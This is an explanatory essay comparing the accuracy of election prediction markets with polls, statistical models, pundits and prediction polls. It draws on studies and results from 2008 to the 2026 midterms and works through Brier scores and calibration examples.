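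Much of the gap for challengers arises because polls leave some voters undecided. A poll with 12% undecided must understate at least one candidate's share of the vote. Gruca and Berg therefore repeated the test after dividing the undecided voters among the candidates in proportion to their support. The polls' average error across the seven races was then 4.2 points, compared with 2.5 for the market, so traders had done more than make this routine adjustment.

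But Gruca and Berg didn't adjust the polls the way they believed traders did. In a hypothetical poll with the incumbent at 48%, the challenger at 40% and 12% undecided, splitting the undecided voters proportionally puts the incumbent ahead by 54.5% to 45.5%. Giving two-thirds of them to the challenger makes it 52% to 48%, cutting the lead from nine points to four. Testing the market against polls adjusted this way would show whether traders knew anything beyond that rule.

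The seven races also took place on the same day, and six of the incumbents were Democrats in a year of sweeping Republican gains. Traders who simply expected a good Republican year would therefore have seemed to understand how challengers perform. The study is reasonable evidence that a market can correct a familiar polling error in a race that few people follow, but it doesn't show that undecided voters still favor challengers today.

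### Hundreds of elections and four sources

Vaughan Williams and Reade (2014), in *How to Forecast an Election*, assembled far more data, with 19,277 poll observations from 394 American elections and prices from Iowa, Intrade and Betfair. They counted how often each source had the eventual winner ahead. Polls did so 71% of the time, Iowa's winner-take-all markets 80%, its vote-share markets 84%, Intrade 84% and Betfair 86%. Polls did worse than the markets in nearly every one of the last 40 weeks before an election, though the gaps narrowed in the last three weeks.

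They didn't damp the polls, but in a two-candidate race that makes no difference to this measure. Damping shrinks a lead without changing who is ahead, so a damped poll picks the same winner as a raw one. (Adding a few points for the incumbent's party could change the leader in a close race.)

The larger problem is that the sources didn't all forecast the same elections. The polls covered hundreds of contests for the House, the Senate and governorships. Iowa's markets covered 38 elections, and most of the vote-share prices came from three presidential races. Only the 2008 presidential election had comparable data from all four sources. Betfair had the right favourite in 99.8% of its observations on that election, but all of those observations concern one outcome. The hit rates may partly reflect which races each exchange chose to list.

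Vaughan Williams and Reade's study provides better evidence on how polls behave. They fitted a line relating polled shares to final shares, and its slope was 0.72 for polls taken 11 to 40 weeks before the election, 0.93 at two to ten weeks and 1.01 in the final week. Their data include primaries with several candidates, so these slopes can't be applied directly to poll leads in a two-party race. But they confirm, in a much broader set of elections, that early leads need shrinking and late ones need little or none.

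The results for prices were less consistent. Favourites won more often than their prices implied on Betfair and Intrade, but less often on Iowa's winner-take-all markets. Erikson and Wlezien had found the opposite for Iowa, that favourites were underpriced, using fewer and partly different elections. These conflicting results give no reliable basis for adjusting an Iowa price in either direction.

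### Iowa's record since 2008

On the eve of the 2008 election, Iowa's vote-share market forecast that Barack Obama would win 53.5% of the two-party vote, according to Marketplace (2008). He won 53.7%. The market's total turnover was $8,342. Gruca and Rietz (2024), in *Iowa Electronic Markets*, put the average error on election eve at 1.34 points across the exchange's presidential vote-share markets up to 2020.

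The 2024 market was much worse. On 29 September, the vote-share price implied 54.5% for the Democrats, a lead of nine points, and the winner-take-all price implied an 85.7% chance that they would win the popular vote. The New York Times polling average had Kamala Harris ahead by three points. Donald Trump won the popular vote by about 1.5 points, according to *Seven lessons I didn't learn from election day*. The vote-share price missed the Democrats' share by about five points, and the polling average missed it by a little over two. Damping the polls would have reduced their error further.

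That price came from a market in which people had traded less than $2,000 worth of vote-share contracts in 16 months. Gruca and Rietz describe how one trader's unusually high bids in late August set last-trade prices that stayed on display after bids and offers had returned to normal. When they combined the quotes from both markets in late September, they got a Democratic lead of six to seven points, which was closer to the result than nine points but further from it than the polls. Old prices were only part of the problem, since the more active winner-take-all market also strongly favoured the Democrats.

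For the 2026 midterms, the exchange opened winner-take-all markets on control of Congress, and Iowa Electronic Markets' *2026 U.S. House Control Winner-Takes-All Market* (2025) kept the $500 limit. On 21 July 2026, the bid on the Republicans losing their House majority was 79 cents and the ask was 87.4 cents. In December 2025, the bid on the Republicans losing the Senate was 2.5 cents and the ask was 40 cents, a range so wide that it barely counts as a forecast.

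### Comparing a price with one poll

A poll taken several months before a presidential election needs correcting before it is compared with a market price. Suppose a poll taken 200 days out gives a candidate 56% of the two-party vote. Removing 60% of the lead reduces that to 52.4%. If the vote-share contract costs 52 cents, the market and the corrected poll roughly agree, although the raw poll is four points higher. If the contract costs 55 cents, the better guess is closer to 52.4% than to 55%, because Iowa's early prices were usually less accurate than corrected polls. The price still deserves some weight, since that record comes from five elections. Someone who doesn't know how much to shrink the poll's lead should use the price instead of the raw poll.

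In the last month, a poll's lead needs less damping, and the main danger is that the one poll is unusual. Ann Selzer's final poll of Iowa in 2024 had Harris ahead by three points in a state that Trump won by 13. The Center for Politics notes that weighting her respondents by how they remembered voting in 2020 would have put Trump ahead by six. That weighting choice would have moved the margin by nine points, far more than any damping factor would at that stage.

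At this horizon the vote-share price is the better starting point, provided people have traded recently and the gap between bid and ask is small. One new poll that disagrees with it should move the forecast only a little. If several pollsters find the same thing, their average deserves at least as much weight as a thinly traded price. To compare a poll with a winner-take-all contract, the reader first has to convert the poll's lead, reduced if necessary, into a probability, allowing for more than sampling error.

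## Markets against polling averages and statistical models, 2008 to 2026

A statistical model is harder for a market to beat than a single poll. The modeller has already averaged the polls, discounted early leads and allowed for error, so traders who only do the same can at best match the model's accuracy. To do better, they have to know something the modeller doesn't or judge the same facts more accurately.

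### State races in 2008

Rothschild (2009), in *Forecasting Elections*, ran this test on the presidential and Senate races of 2008, state by state. He took poll-based forecasts from FiveThirtyEight, a site that Nate Silver had started that year, and prices from Intrade. Since FiveThirtyEight had corrected the polls for their known faults, Rothschild corrected the prices as well, using a formula for the favourite-longshot bias:

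corrected probability = Φ(1.64 × Φ⁻¹(price))

Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations from the mean of a bell curve, and Φ converts it back. A price of 66 cents is 0.41 standard deviations above the mean. Multiplying by 1.64 gives 0.68, which corresponds to a probability of 75%. A 90-cent price becomes 98%, and a 50-cent price stays at 50%. Economists had estimated the 1.64 from earlier presidential markets.

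The corrected prices were more accurate than the corrected polls early in the campaign and in uncertain races. They also contained information the poll-based forecasts lacked.

Part of that advantage may come from the formula rather than the traders. Suppose 20 favourites trade at 80 cents and 19 of them win. The raw prices have a Brier score of 0.070, and the formula improves it to 0.049 by raising each favourite's probability to 92%. If only 14 win, the formula worsens the score from 0.220 to 0.257. Few states produced upsets in 2008, and McClure notes that Silver's model picked the winner in 49 of 50. The states also voted on the same day, so a correction that improved the forecast for one state probably did so for most.

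### Final odds from 2012 to 2024

The table shows the chance that a leading exchange and FiveThirtyEight gave the actual result of each election just before the vote. The market figures are approximate because prices moved by a few points on the last day and differed between exchanges.

| Election | What happened | Market | FiveThirtyEight |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2012, president | Obama beat Romney | 67% (Intrade) | 91% |
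| 2016, president | Trump beat Clinton | 18% (Betfair) | 29% |
| 2020, president | Biden beat Trump | 65% (Betfair) | 89% |
| 2022, Senate | Democrats kept control | 28% (PredictIt) | 41% |
| 2022, House | Republicans won control | 90% (PredictIt) | 84% |
| 2024, president | Trump beat Harris | 60% (Polymarket) | 50% |

FiveThirtyEight did better in four of the six. Its Brier score is 0.19. The market's is 0.27, which is slightly worse than giving every outcome a 50% chance would score. Multiplying together the ratios of the probabilities they gave to the actual outcomes favours FiveThirtyEight by a little over 3 to 1. That is modest evidence for FiveThirtyEight and weaker evidence for models in general, because FiveThirtyEight was one of the better ones.

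In 2016, for example, HuffPost's model gave Clinton a 98% chance. Someone who had relied on HuffPost that year and on FiveThirtyEight in the other elections would also have had a Brier score of 0.27. Both sites used much the same polls, but FiveThirtyEight assumed larger polling errors. By the formula Φ(lead ÷ σ), where σ is the typical polling error, HuffPost's 98% implies a σ only about a quarter as large as FiveThirtyEight's 71% does on the same lead. FiveThirtyEight also expected polls in similar states to err in the same direction, which they did. Traders' odds fell between the two models' forecasts, as did the New York Times model's 85%.

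In 2012 traders were instead much less confident than the model. Rothschild's formula for correcting favourite-longshot bias would have raised Intrade's 67% for Obama to about 76%, so the bias explains less than half of the gap with FiveThirtyEight's 91%. Betfair's customers were more confident of Obama than Intrade's were.

The market's 2020 forecast was better than its score suggests. *The Economist*'s model gave Joe Biden a 97% chance of winning and FiveThirtyEight's gave him 89%, while traders gave him about 65%. Biden won, so both models got far better Brier scores than the market, but those scores don't account for the margin of victory. The polls had overstated his lead, and the traders who doubted them were right. He won Arizona, Georgia and Wisconsin by less than a point each, and without them he would have had 269 electoral votes, one short of a majority.

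### Thirteen states in 2020

*Models, Markets, and the Forecasting of Elections* compared PredictIt's prices in 13 battleground states with *The Economist*'s model, which combined polls with "fundamentals" (background conditions such as the state of the economy). The market was more accurate months before the election, but the model did better as the election approached.

A simple average of the two beat both of them over the whole campaign. That may seem odd, since an average can't be better than both forecasts on any single state and day. The algebra is short:

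Brier score of the average = average of the two Brier scores − (gap between the forecasts)² ÷ 4

Suppose a candidate wins two states. The model gives her 90% in one and 60% in the other, and the market gives her 60% and 90%. Each source has a Brier score of 0.085. The average forecast is 75% in both states, which has a better score of 0.0625. Each source was better than the average in one state and worse in the other. Averaging therefore helps when the forecasts differ a lot and each is more accurate in some of the races. If they are usually three points apart, the gain is about 0.0002, too small to matter.

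### Traders and the polls' Democratic lean

*Diversity, Efficiency, and Incentives in Political Prediction Markets* (2026) tracks the 2024 presidential race day by day from 1 July. Polymarket's prices rose and fell broadly in line with three models: FiveThirtyEight's, *The Economist*'s and the one Silver now publishes in Silver Bulletin. From mid-August, though, traders consistently gave Trump a better chance than the models did. Kalshi opened its market in October, and its prices stayed close to Polymarket's. While both markets were open, Polymarket's average price for Trump was 59.5 cents, 2.4 cents above Kalshi's. During that period, one trader was buying an enormous number of Trump contracts on Polymarket.

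For a while in early September 2024, Silver's model also made Trump the clear favourite, largely because of its convention adjustment. The model was built to allow for a temporary rise in a candidate's polls after the party convention, and it lowered Harris's chances when hers didn't rise. The paper suggests that this adjustment was a defect in the 2024 model. Market prices didn't make the same move, so traders evidently weren't copying every change in the best-known model.

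Silver's final polling average in 2024 had Harris ahead by 48.6% to 47.6%, according to *Nate Silver Reveals ‘Insane’ Pattern in Final Election Forecasts* (Forster, 2026). From figures like these, the models gave each candidate close to a 50% chance, because a narrow lead in the national vote does not guarantee a majority in the Electoral College. Trump won, and the exchanges made their reputation on this election. But if a market gave him a 60% chance and a model gave him 50%, his win makes the market's forecast only 1.2 times as likely to be the right one.

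In the 2020, 2022 and 2024 elections, traders gave Republicans a better chance than the main models did, which suggests a habit of distrusting Democratic leads. In *Midterm polls, prediction markets ride "blue wave" to death or glory* (Croucher, 2026), the Columbia statistician Andrew Gelman said that polls had leaned too far toward the Democrats in the last three presidential elections, typically by two or three points, but had been fairly accurate in the 2018 and 2022 midterms. Such a habit would therefore have helped traders in 2024, looked reasonable in 2020 and hurt them in the 2022 Senate contest. The habit is only an inference from a few prices, but it is a simpler explanation than traders having new information each time.

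### Control of Congress in 2026

Democrats led in both the polls and the markets going into the midterms. Croucher reports that two days before the vote, they led the national House vote by 8.2 points in the RealClearPolling average and by 8.7 in Silver's. Kalshi's prices implied a 92% chance of a Democratic House and a 69% chance of a Democratic Senate, and Polymarket's implied 94% and 72%. These prices rose a little more before the polls closed.

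Morris collected the final forecasts in the table. He runs FiftyPlusOne, which sells access to its forecasts, so he has a financial interest in the comparison.

| Forecaster | Chance of a Democratic House | Chance of a Democratic Senate |
| --- | --- | --- |
| FiftyPlusOne | 98% | 79% |
| Silver Bulletin | 96% | 82% |
| Polymarket | 94.5% | 76% |
| Kalshi | 94% | 75.5% |
| The Economist | 92% to 93% | about 50% |
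| VoteHub | 89% | between 50% and 65% |
| Decision Desk HQ | 84% | between 50% and 65% |

(Morris gives only a range of Brier scores for the last two Senate forecasts, and the percentages here follow from that range.)

Democrats won both chambers, with between 255 and 260 House seats in the count two days later. The forecaster most confident of a Democratic win in each chamber therefore had the best Brier score for it. For the House, FiftyPlusOne scored 0.0003, compared with 0.003 for Polymarket and 0.004 for Kalshi. For the Senate, Silver Bulletin scored best at 0.032, followed by FiftyPlusOne at 0.043, Polymarket at 0.056 and Kalshi at 0.060.

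These gaps are very weak evidence, though they look impressive as multiples. A Democratic House was 1.04 times as likely under FiftyPlusOne's forecast as under Kalshi's, and a Democratic Senate 1.05 times. Even if the two results were independent, which they weren't, together they would favour FiftyPlusOne by only 1.09 to 1. Morris says small differences in modelling could have put any of several outlets first in the House.

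The ranking also depends on treating Kalshi's uncorrected prices as probabilities. Rothschild's formula turns Kalshi's 94% into 99.5% and its 75.5% into 87%, and both corrected forecasts would have beaten every model in the table. Bürgi and colleagues estimated a much smaller correction from Kalshi's history, which gives about 95.5% and 76% and would leave the ranking unchanged. Two results are too few to show which correction was right.

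The table shows how much the models differed from one another. Both exchanges forecast the Senate much better than three of the models did, and the House better than the average model. A reader who picked a model at random would probably have done worse than one who used a market price, though a reader who already trusted Silver or Morris would have done slightly better with that forecaster's model. Croucher's article appeared two days before the vote, when nobody knew which of these forecasters would be "the better ones".

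### The months before the vote

FiftyPlusOne has a stronger claim over the whole campaign. From late May to election day, its model gave Democrats an average 89% chance of winning the House, compared with 87% on Polymarket and 84% on Kalshi. For the Senate, the averages were 57%, 52% and 51%. From 1 August, the model beat Kalshi on control of each chamber every day, and it beat Polymarket on all 95 days for the Senate and 93 for the House.

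Morris points out that anyone who had bet on his forecast would have made money. The profit would have been large, since contracts on a Democratic Senate cost about half a dollar on average and paid a dollar. But the bets all depended on the same outcome, and every one would have lost if Republicans had narrowly held the Senate.

Individual races provide more evidence. In Senate races, FiftyPlusOne's forecasts beat Kalshi's prices on 94 of the 95 days and Polymarket's on 92. In House races, the markets had a slight edge for much of the summer, and the model overtook them in the autumn. The markets' summer edge in the House weakens the idea that models always lead early, because the House has by far the most contests.

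The New York Times, which had no competing forecast of its own to promote, found that market prices were better than models only near election day, according to its analysis as quoted by Political Wire. Morris (2026), in *The New York Times finds FiftyPlusOne was the most accurate forecaster*, adds that the analysis covered only individual races, starting 90 days before the vote, and that his model had the best score over the whole period. He concedes that the markets beat it in individual races in the final days.

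One forecaster can score better over the whole period and another over the last week. In an invented example, a market's Brier score is worse than a model's by 0.002 on each of the first 85 days and better by 0.02 on each of the last five. The market falls behind by a total of 0.17 and then makes up only 0.10, so the model wins overall, even though the market's daily lead at the end was ten times the model's earlier lead. Morris argues that the early months matter most, because campaigns and investors are then deciding where to put their money. He is right about those groups, but a newspaper editor planning election night needs the forecast from the day before.

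Scores for late forecasts in two other comparisons are only loosely consistent with the Times's finding. In McClure's count of House districts, Polymarket was slightly but not decisively ahead of Silver's model on the eve of the vote. Good Judgment calculated a Brier score of 0.101 for Polymarket's forecasts of 16 Senate races that same day, assuming the Democrat would win in Alaska. Polymarket gave the Democrats a 43% chance of winning Iowa and a 26% chance of winning South Carolina, and they won both.

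### Silver, Mansour and the question of credit

On election morning, Silver compared Polymarket's prices with the final forecasts of his model, FLIPR, and called the agreement "pretty insane". The two differed by only three points in the average state. Forster reports that traders were more optimistic than FLIPR about the Democrats in Alaska and Missouri, and more sceptical in Iowa, Kansas and Maine, where polls had missed before.

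With gaps this small, scoring can't show which of the two is better. By the method used earlier to work out how many contests are needed, it would take about 4,400 independent close races to tell apart two forecasters who differ by three points, and a midterm has a few dozen. Useful evidence has to come from races where the two forecasts differed by much more than average.

*Nate Silver Brawls With Kalshi CEO Over Who Deserves Credit* (Boniello, 2026) reprints a long message that Tarek Mansour, Kalshi's chief executive, posted on X the night after the election. He wrote that Washington's "elites" had been certain the markets were wrong, and that the favourites in prediction markets had won 479 of the first 487 races. He attributed this record to the markets' ability to collect knowledge scattered among millions of people, including those who know their hometown better than any national pundit.

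"Give me a break," Silver replied. He thought the polls and models had provided the direction, and that traders deserved credit for being smart enough to trust them. He added that the better models gave the outcome a higher probability than the markets did, and "got there more quickly".

Mansour's figure doesn't support his explanation. If prices and model forecasts were three points apart in the average state, they had the same favourite nearly everywhere, so a model would have a similar count. To show that scattered local knowledge mattered, he would need races in which the price differed from the models and was right. Iowa and South Carolina are poor evidence for his explanation.

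Silver's argument about direction is stronger, but he could identify "the better election models" only after the votes were counted, and that group includes his own. If traders had trusted *The Economist* on the Senate, they would have priced it at about 50%. They instead priced it at about 76%, so they at least chose well among the models, which is useful to a reader without strong views about modelling.

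### Yglesias's test of the 2026 primaries

Markets should find it easier to beat polls and models in primaries, because voters can't fall back on party loyalty, polls are scarce and few forecasters publish models. As described earlier, Yglesias found that prices in the 2026 primaries were well calibrated.

He doubts that this amounts to much new information. In American elections, he writes, good calibration is hard to distinguish from the claim that "assuming the polls are correct is a good betting strategy". In the Democratic primary for governor of Wisconsin, the eventual loser led the polls, and traders took that lead to mean near-certain victory. He still finds prices useful as an index of conventional wisdom, which used to be hard to measure. For instance, they show that a boom in Marco Rubio's chances for the 2028 Republican nomination had faded by September.

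The markets had other misses that season. In May, Kalshi's traders gave Representative Thomas Massie about a 75% chance in his Kentucky primary, and he lost. In June, traders on both exchanges gave Spencer Pratt, a reality-television personality, a similar chance of reaching the second round of the Los Angeles mayoral election, and he came third, according to Fortune. Croucher also cites Angie Nixon, who won Florida's Democratic Senate primary after her contract traded below 10 cents on Kalshi. Yglesias's count is a better guide than these examples, because calibrated prices would still produce a few memorable misses among all the year's primaries.

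Calibration, however, doesn't show whether prices add anything to polls. Testing that requires comparing races in which the other forecast is the same but the prices differ. Suppose a model (or a poll turned into a probability) gives the favourite a 60% chance in each of 200 races, and the price is 70 cents in half of them and 50 cents in the other half. If traders are copying the model and adding noise, favourites will win about 60% of the time in both groups. If traders have information the model lacks, favourites will win about 70% of the time in the first group and 50% in the second. If the races are independent, a 20-point difference would be about three standard errors, which is fairly convincing.

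Until someone runs this analysis on the 2026 primaries, "adding little" is a reasonable judgement about the races that both polls and traders covered. It applies less to primaries that nobody polled, where a calibrated market price may be the only forecast available.

### Do traders copy the models?

Several of the political scientists Croucher interviewed think that prices largely reflect the polls. Alan Abramowitz of Emory University therefore ignores the prices. Gelman, whose view is milder, sees prices as bettors' reading of the polls and of other clues such as early voting, so he doesn't think of markets as competing with polling.

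Traders have not simply copied the models since 2012. Their odds were more than 20 points below FiveThirtyEight's in both 2012 and 2020, and in 2024 they ignored a swing in Silver's model. But such departures are informative only if they tend to be in the right direction, and here the record is mixed. Traders were right in 2024 and wrong about the Senate in 2022. Their departure in 2020 was defensible, although it gave them a worse score.

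The 2026 midterms gave traders an unusually good opportunity to beat the poll-based models, because the polls understated the Democrats' national lead by about five points. Anyone with good information from outside the polls should have given the Democrats better chances than the models did. Traders instead gave them lower chances of winning the House and the Senate than the two best models did. They also gave the Democrats lower chances than FLIPR did in Iowa and Kansas, and the Democrats won both.

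They may have been correcting for a polling bias that appears only when Trump is on the ballot. Robert Erikson told Croucher that Republican Senate candidates beat their polls in those years, but that the bias disappeared in 2018 and 2022, when Trump wasn't on the ballot. Polls had also recently erred in the opposite direction. In November 2025, as Abramowitz pointed out, the polling average understated the Democrat by about 10 points in New Jersey's race for governor and by five in Virginia's. Traders could have used those results to buy Democratic contracts a year in advance, and perhaps some did, but not enough to push prices past the best models' forecasts.

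Timing is another test of copying, because whoever copies has to move second. In Kansas, Good Judgment recorded a Polymarket price of 38% for the Democrat on 26 October and 53% a week later, the day before he won. FLIPR was still more confident in him at the end, so the price was moving toward the model's forecast. This fits Silver's claim that the models moved first, but a late poll could also have shifted both, and one state isn't enough to tell which explanation is right. A proper test would compare daily changes in prices and forecasts across many races to see which tended to predict the other.

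Models can also copy markets. Using market prices as an input pulls a model's forecast toward the market's, so agreement between the two is no longer independent evidence. Fortune quotes Silver as saying that markets are not "a good substitute for polls" and do not belong in models. *Where we disagree with the markets* (2026), a page from the smaller forecaster Call the Map, labels its comparison with prices "never a forecast input". Such statements help readers judge whether a model and a market count as two separate opinions.

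*Models, Markets, and the Forecasting of Elections* proposes testing a statistical model by having a bot trade on its probabilities in a betting market, with a set budget and tolerance for risk. If the bot makes money, the model contained information that the market prices lacked. The bot can also produce a hybrid forecast, because its trades pull the price toward the model's probability by an amount that depends on its budget.

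### Early votes, late news and races without polls

Markets are most likely to reveal independent information in races where traders can use evidence that the model doesn't. Nevada's race for governor looked like one. On election day, Polymarket gave the Democrat, Aaron Ford, an 81% chance of beating the Republican governor, Joe Lombardo, while FLIPR gave Ford just over 50%. Silver suggested that bettors were reacting to early-voting data or the vote so far that day. Democrats had built a six-point turnout lead during early voting.

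Call the Map recorded the price at 78% three days earlier, so at most three points came from events on the day. Early votes could account for much of the rest, and with about $1 million traded, the price was not stale. But converting early votes into a probability is error-prone. A party may lead in early turnout because it has more supporters, or because its supporters have switched from voting on election day to voting early. Traders can use such data before anyone has worked out how to model it, so they can also be the first to misread it.

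The Nevada result alone would be weak evidence of whether the market or the model forecasts better. A Ford win is 1.6 times as likely under the market's 81% price as under the model's 50%, and a loss is 2.6 times as likely under the model. A better test would include every race, over several elections, in which the price moved away from the model after early-vote figures came out.

In House districts with little or no polling, a model relies on past votes, fundraising and expert ratings, so Mansour's well-informed neighbour should have the greatest advantage there. Three days before the vote, Call the Map found that the market price implied a 76% chance for the Democrat in Michigan's 10th district, compared with 30% in its own model. In Iowa's 3rd, the figures were 86% and 45%. Traders had put only $31,000 and $25,000 into the two markets, and a price from so little trading might reflect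 good local knowledge, one enthusiast's opinion or somebody else's model. Call the Map's model also gave the Democrats lower chances nationally than Polymarket's traders did, by 13 points in the Senate and 11 in the House, so some of the gap in these districts probably reflects the model's general caution rather than local knowledge.

Christopher Wlezien, Erikson's co-author, raised a different doubt with Croucher. He wondered why Kalshi and Polymarket would price the same outcome differently for long periods if traders were good at using information. Currency traders would quickly exploit such a gap.

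Trading costs can explain small gaps between exchanges. At the prices Croucher reports, someone could buy a Democratic Senate for 69 cents on Kalshi and bet against it for 28 cents on Polymarket, paying 97 cents for a certain dollar. At the rate Kalshi charged takers in early 2025, the fee on the first purchase would be 1.5 cents. The spread on either exchange could easily use up the remaining 1.5 cents, and the money would be tied up on both exchanges. Costs can't explain a lasting gap of ten points. A gap of two or three points shows only that a single exchange's price isn't exact to the nearest point, so a difference that small between a model's forecast and the price isn't a real disagreement.

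### Three months, three weeks and one day before the vote

The evidence conflicts on whether markets forecast better than polls and models three months before an election. Corrected prices did better than corrected polls early in 2008, and raw prices did better than *The Economist*'s model early in 2020, but in 2026 the best model did better than the markets on control of Congress from the summer onward. The sensible forecast is therefore the average of the price and the models. If several models are available, averaging them first is safer than guessing which will turn out best, given that the 2026 Senate forecasts ranged from about 50% to 82%.

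In the invented race for governor, three weeks before the election, Adams has a 58% chance of winning in the model and 66% in the market. The average is 62%. If one of the two forecasts is exactly right, using the other adds 0.0064 to the expected Brier score, while using the average adds 0.0016. Before using the average, a reader should check when the model's last poll was taken and whether anything has happened since. News that broke yesterday is a reason to move toward the market's 66%. If there is no news and the exchange has seen little trading, the model should get more than half the weight.

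On the last day, the price is the better starting point for a single race with plenty of trading, because it can reflect early votes and late news that the model has missed. The 2026 results support this by a small margin for individual races, but not for control of a chamber, where the two best models were still ahead of both exchanges on the final morning and an average remains the better choice. When a heavily traded price is 30 points from a good model's forecast on the eve of the vote, the traders are probably reacting to something specific, which is worth identifying before adopting their number.

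## Markets against pundits, expert panels and skilled forecasters

Market prices can also be compared with human judgement. People use the word "expert" for television commentators, race raters, trained forecasters and scientists, but these groups have very different records against markets. By 2026, AI systems had also become serious rivals to markets.

### Pundits and specialists

A commentator who says that Baker "could still pull this off" can't be wrong, because the remark fits either a win or a loss. To score a forecast, a reader needs a defined event, a deadline and a probability, and commentators have little reason to supply them. Yglesias, himself an opinion writer, says journalists have weak incentives to be correct, and that the incentives are strongest in the business press, whose customers need accurate information. Penn Today's *Penn Scientists Show Prediction Polls Can Outdo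 Prediction Markets* adds that people in power often use vague wording so that nobody can prove them wrong later.

From the mid-1980s to 2003, the psychologist Philip Tetlock collected more than 82,000 probability forecasts from 284 people who earned a living by commenting or advising on politics and economics. A typical question had three possible outcomes: no change, more of something (such as economic growth) or less of it. In *Expert Political Judgment* (2005), he reported that the average expert was about as accurate as someone who gave all three outcomes the same chance. Simple rules, such as assuming the recent trend would continue, did better. Experts did little better in their own fields than outside them, and those most in demand from the media tended to do worse.

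Knowledgeable people can score this badly if they are overconfident. With three outcomes, the Brier score adds up the squared gaps between the forecast and the result for each outcome, so giving each a one-third chance always scores 0.67. An expert who puts 80% on one outcome and 10% on each of the others scores 0.06 when right and 1.46 when wrong. If she is right half the time, which is much better than guessing, she averages 0.76, a worse score than someone who knows nothing and gives each outcome an equal chance. She would have to be right 57% of the time to match that person's score.

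Tetlock didn't compare his experts with market prices. *Information Aggregation with Costly Information Acquisition* (2024) reports that Cowgill and Zitzewitz found internal markets at Google and Ford more accurate than professional forecasters. *Prediction Markets Beat the Weather Forecast on Tomorrow's High Temperature* (2026) reports that the market also beat weather forecasters, who should be harder to beat because they find out every day whether they were right.

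### Race ratings as probabilities

Race raters are easier to score than commentators because an analyst can use past results to convert their categories into probabilities. If raters put 200 past races under "leans" and the favourite won 170 of them, the next "leans" favourite gets an 85% chance, while a candidate in a toss-up gets 50%. Including results from the election being forecast would give the raters the benefit of hindsight.

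The conversion loses detail. If half of the "leans" favourites really have a 75% chance and the other half 95%, giving them all 85% is perfectly calibrated but adds 0.01 to the expected Brier score in those races. That is nearly three times the gap between Polymarket and Silver's model across the 2026 House races.

Many election raters use seven categories, from "solid Democratic" to "solid Republican". *Research Summary*, a review of work on forecasting tournaments, describes a test in which researchers rounded people's probabilities to a few levels to see whether accuracy fell. Forecasters as a group benefited from more than seven levels, and the best 2% from at least 11. The questions were about world affairs, but rounding should reduce accuracy less in House elections, where most seats are solid for one party.

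In 2026 Morris compared his model with the raters, including the Cook Political Report, and with the markets. His model had a better Brier score than both on control of each chamber over the whole campaign, and he reports that it was better calibrated than both in individual seats. These results don't establish whether the raters or the markets did better.

Polymarket did worse than a pundit's rating would have in one Senate race and better in another. In Iowa, it gave the winning Democrat a 43% chance, for a Brier score of 0.32, while a toss-up rating would have scored 0.25. In South Carolina, it gave the winner 26% and scored 0.55, while a "leans Republican" rating converted to 15% would have scored 0.72. A toss-up rating does relatively well whenever the market leans the wrong way, so two races can't settle whether markets or ratings are more accurate.

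### How a prediction poll works

In 2011 IARPA, a research agency for the US intelligence services, started a four-year forecasting tournament between university teams. The questions covered world affairs, such as whether a leader would stay in power. Tetlock and Barbara Mellers led the winning team, the Good Judgment Project. *Forecasting tournaments* (Tetlock, Mellers and colleagues, 2014) credits the team's success to training against common biases, teamwork, better ways of combining forecasts, and promoting the best forecasters to elite teams of "superforecasters". *Research Summary* estimates accuracy gains of about 10% from training, 10% from teamwork and 35% from combining forecasts with an algorithm instead of a simple average.

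Most of the project's volunteers took part in prediction polls. Unlike an opinion poll, a prediction poll asks people for the probability that an event will happen, and lets them revise it until the question closes. An algorithm then combines the answers. Dana, Atanasov and colleagues (2019), in *Are markets more accurate than polls?*, describe one version, which has three steps:

1. Keep only the most recent 20% of forecasts, since older ones miss the latest news.
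2. Give each forecaster a weight between 0.1 and 1 based on past Brier scores, and raise it to the fourth power. The worst forecaster then counts for one ten-thousandth as much as the best.
3. Sharpen the weighted average, p, by moving it away from 50%.

The formula for the last step is

sharpened probability = p² ÷ (p² + (1 − p)²)

Suppose three recent forecasts are 80%, 70% and 40%, from people with weights of 1, 0.8 and 0.5. The simple average is 63%. Raised to the fourth power, the weights become 1, 0.41 and 0.06, so the weighted average is 76%. Sharpening raises it to just over 90%.

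That last jump makes sense when forecasters have different evidence. Suppose two forecasters start at 50%, and each finds a different piece of evidence that would justify 70% on its own. Their average is 70%, but someone with both pieces of evidence should say about 84%, which is what the formula gives. If both had read the same newspaper article, 70% would be right and sharpening would make the forecast overconfident. The project chose the amount of sharpening based on earlier years' results, which reflect how much its forecasters' information usually overlapped.

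Sharpening squares the odds, which is equivalent to using a slope of 2 in Le's adjustment of market prices. The slope for Kalshi's political prices a few days before resolution was similar, at 1.83. A fair comparison between polls and markets should therefore allow that prices may need sharpening too.

### The Good Judgment Project experiment

The project also ran a prediction market and assigned people to it at random. This avoids a problem with most comparisons, in which people who choose to trade may know more than people who answer surveys. In *Distilling the Wisdom of Crowds* (2017), Pavel Atanasov and colleagues reported results from more than 2,400 people who forecast 261 events over two seasons. Some traded on an exchange that ranked them by earnings. Others gave probabilities, alone or in teams, and the project ranked them by Brier score. Penn Today reports that the teams had up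 to 15 members and that the experiment excluded superforecasters.

Market prices were more accurate than a simple average of the team polls, but the polls beat the market once the algorithm had weighted and sharpened them. Atanasov, writing in Scientific American's *The Best Bet in Crowd Prediction*, puts the reduction in error at 10% to 20%. The polls' advantage was greatest early in long-running questions. A possible reason, according to *Research Summary*, is that uncertain traders leave wide gaps between bids and asks, so few trades take place.

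Traders had no teams, so part of the polls' win may have come from teamwork. In the tournament's third year, Dana and colleagues removed that difference by assigning 535 volunteers to a market and making them state a probability every time they placed an order. The same people, looking at the same screen, produced both a price and a prediction poll. The table gives the average Brier scores on 113 yes/no questions. Dana and colleagues use a scale from 0 to 2, so their scores are halved here to match the usual 0-to-1 scale.

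| Forecast | Brier score |
| --- | --- |
| Simple average of stated beliefs | 0.142 |
| Market price | 0.114 |
| Weighted and sharpened beliefs | 0.105 |
| Price and beliefs combined | 0.105 |

The algorithm's lead over the market could easily be luck (p = 0.15). The combined forecast has the same average score as the algorithm, but it beat the market price more consistently across questions, so its lead is statistically significant (p = 0.004). The traders evidently had information that the price did not reflect.

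One likely cause is that a market gives more influence to people who bet more, and they don't always know more. Atanasov notes that forecasters who rated themselves as experts on a topic were not reliably more accurate than others, and that traders were often poor at judging when to bet heavily. Traders were also sometimes careless, placing 16% of orders at prices that implied a loss by their own stated probabilities.

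None of the traders had money at stake on a forecast. Participants who traded on at least 25 events received a $250 gift card regardless of how well they did. Atanasov acknowledges that a market with thousands of people and serious money might have done better. The experiment is good evidence against relying on a market with a few hundred players and no cash prizes, but much weaker evidence against relying on a busy presidential market on Polymarket.

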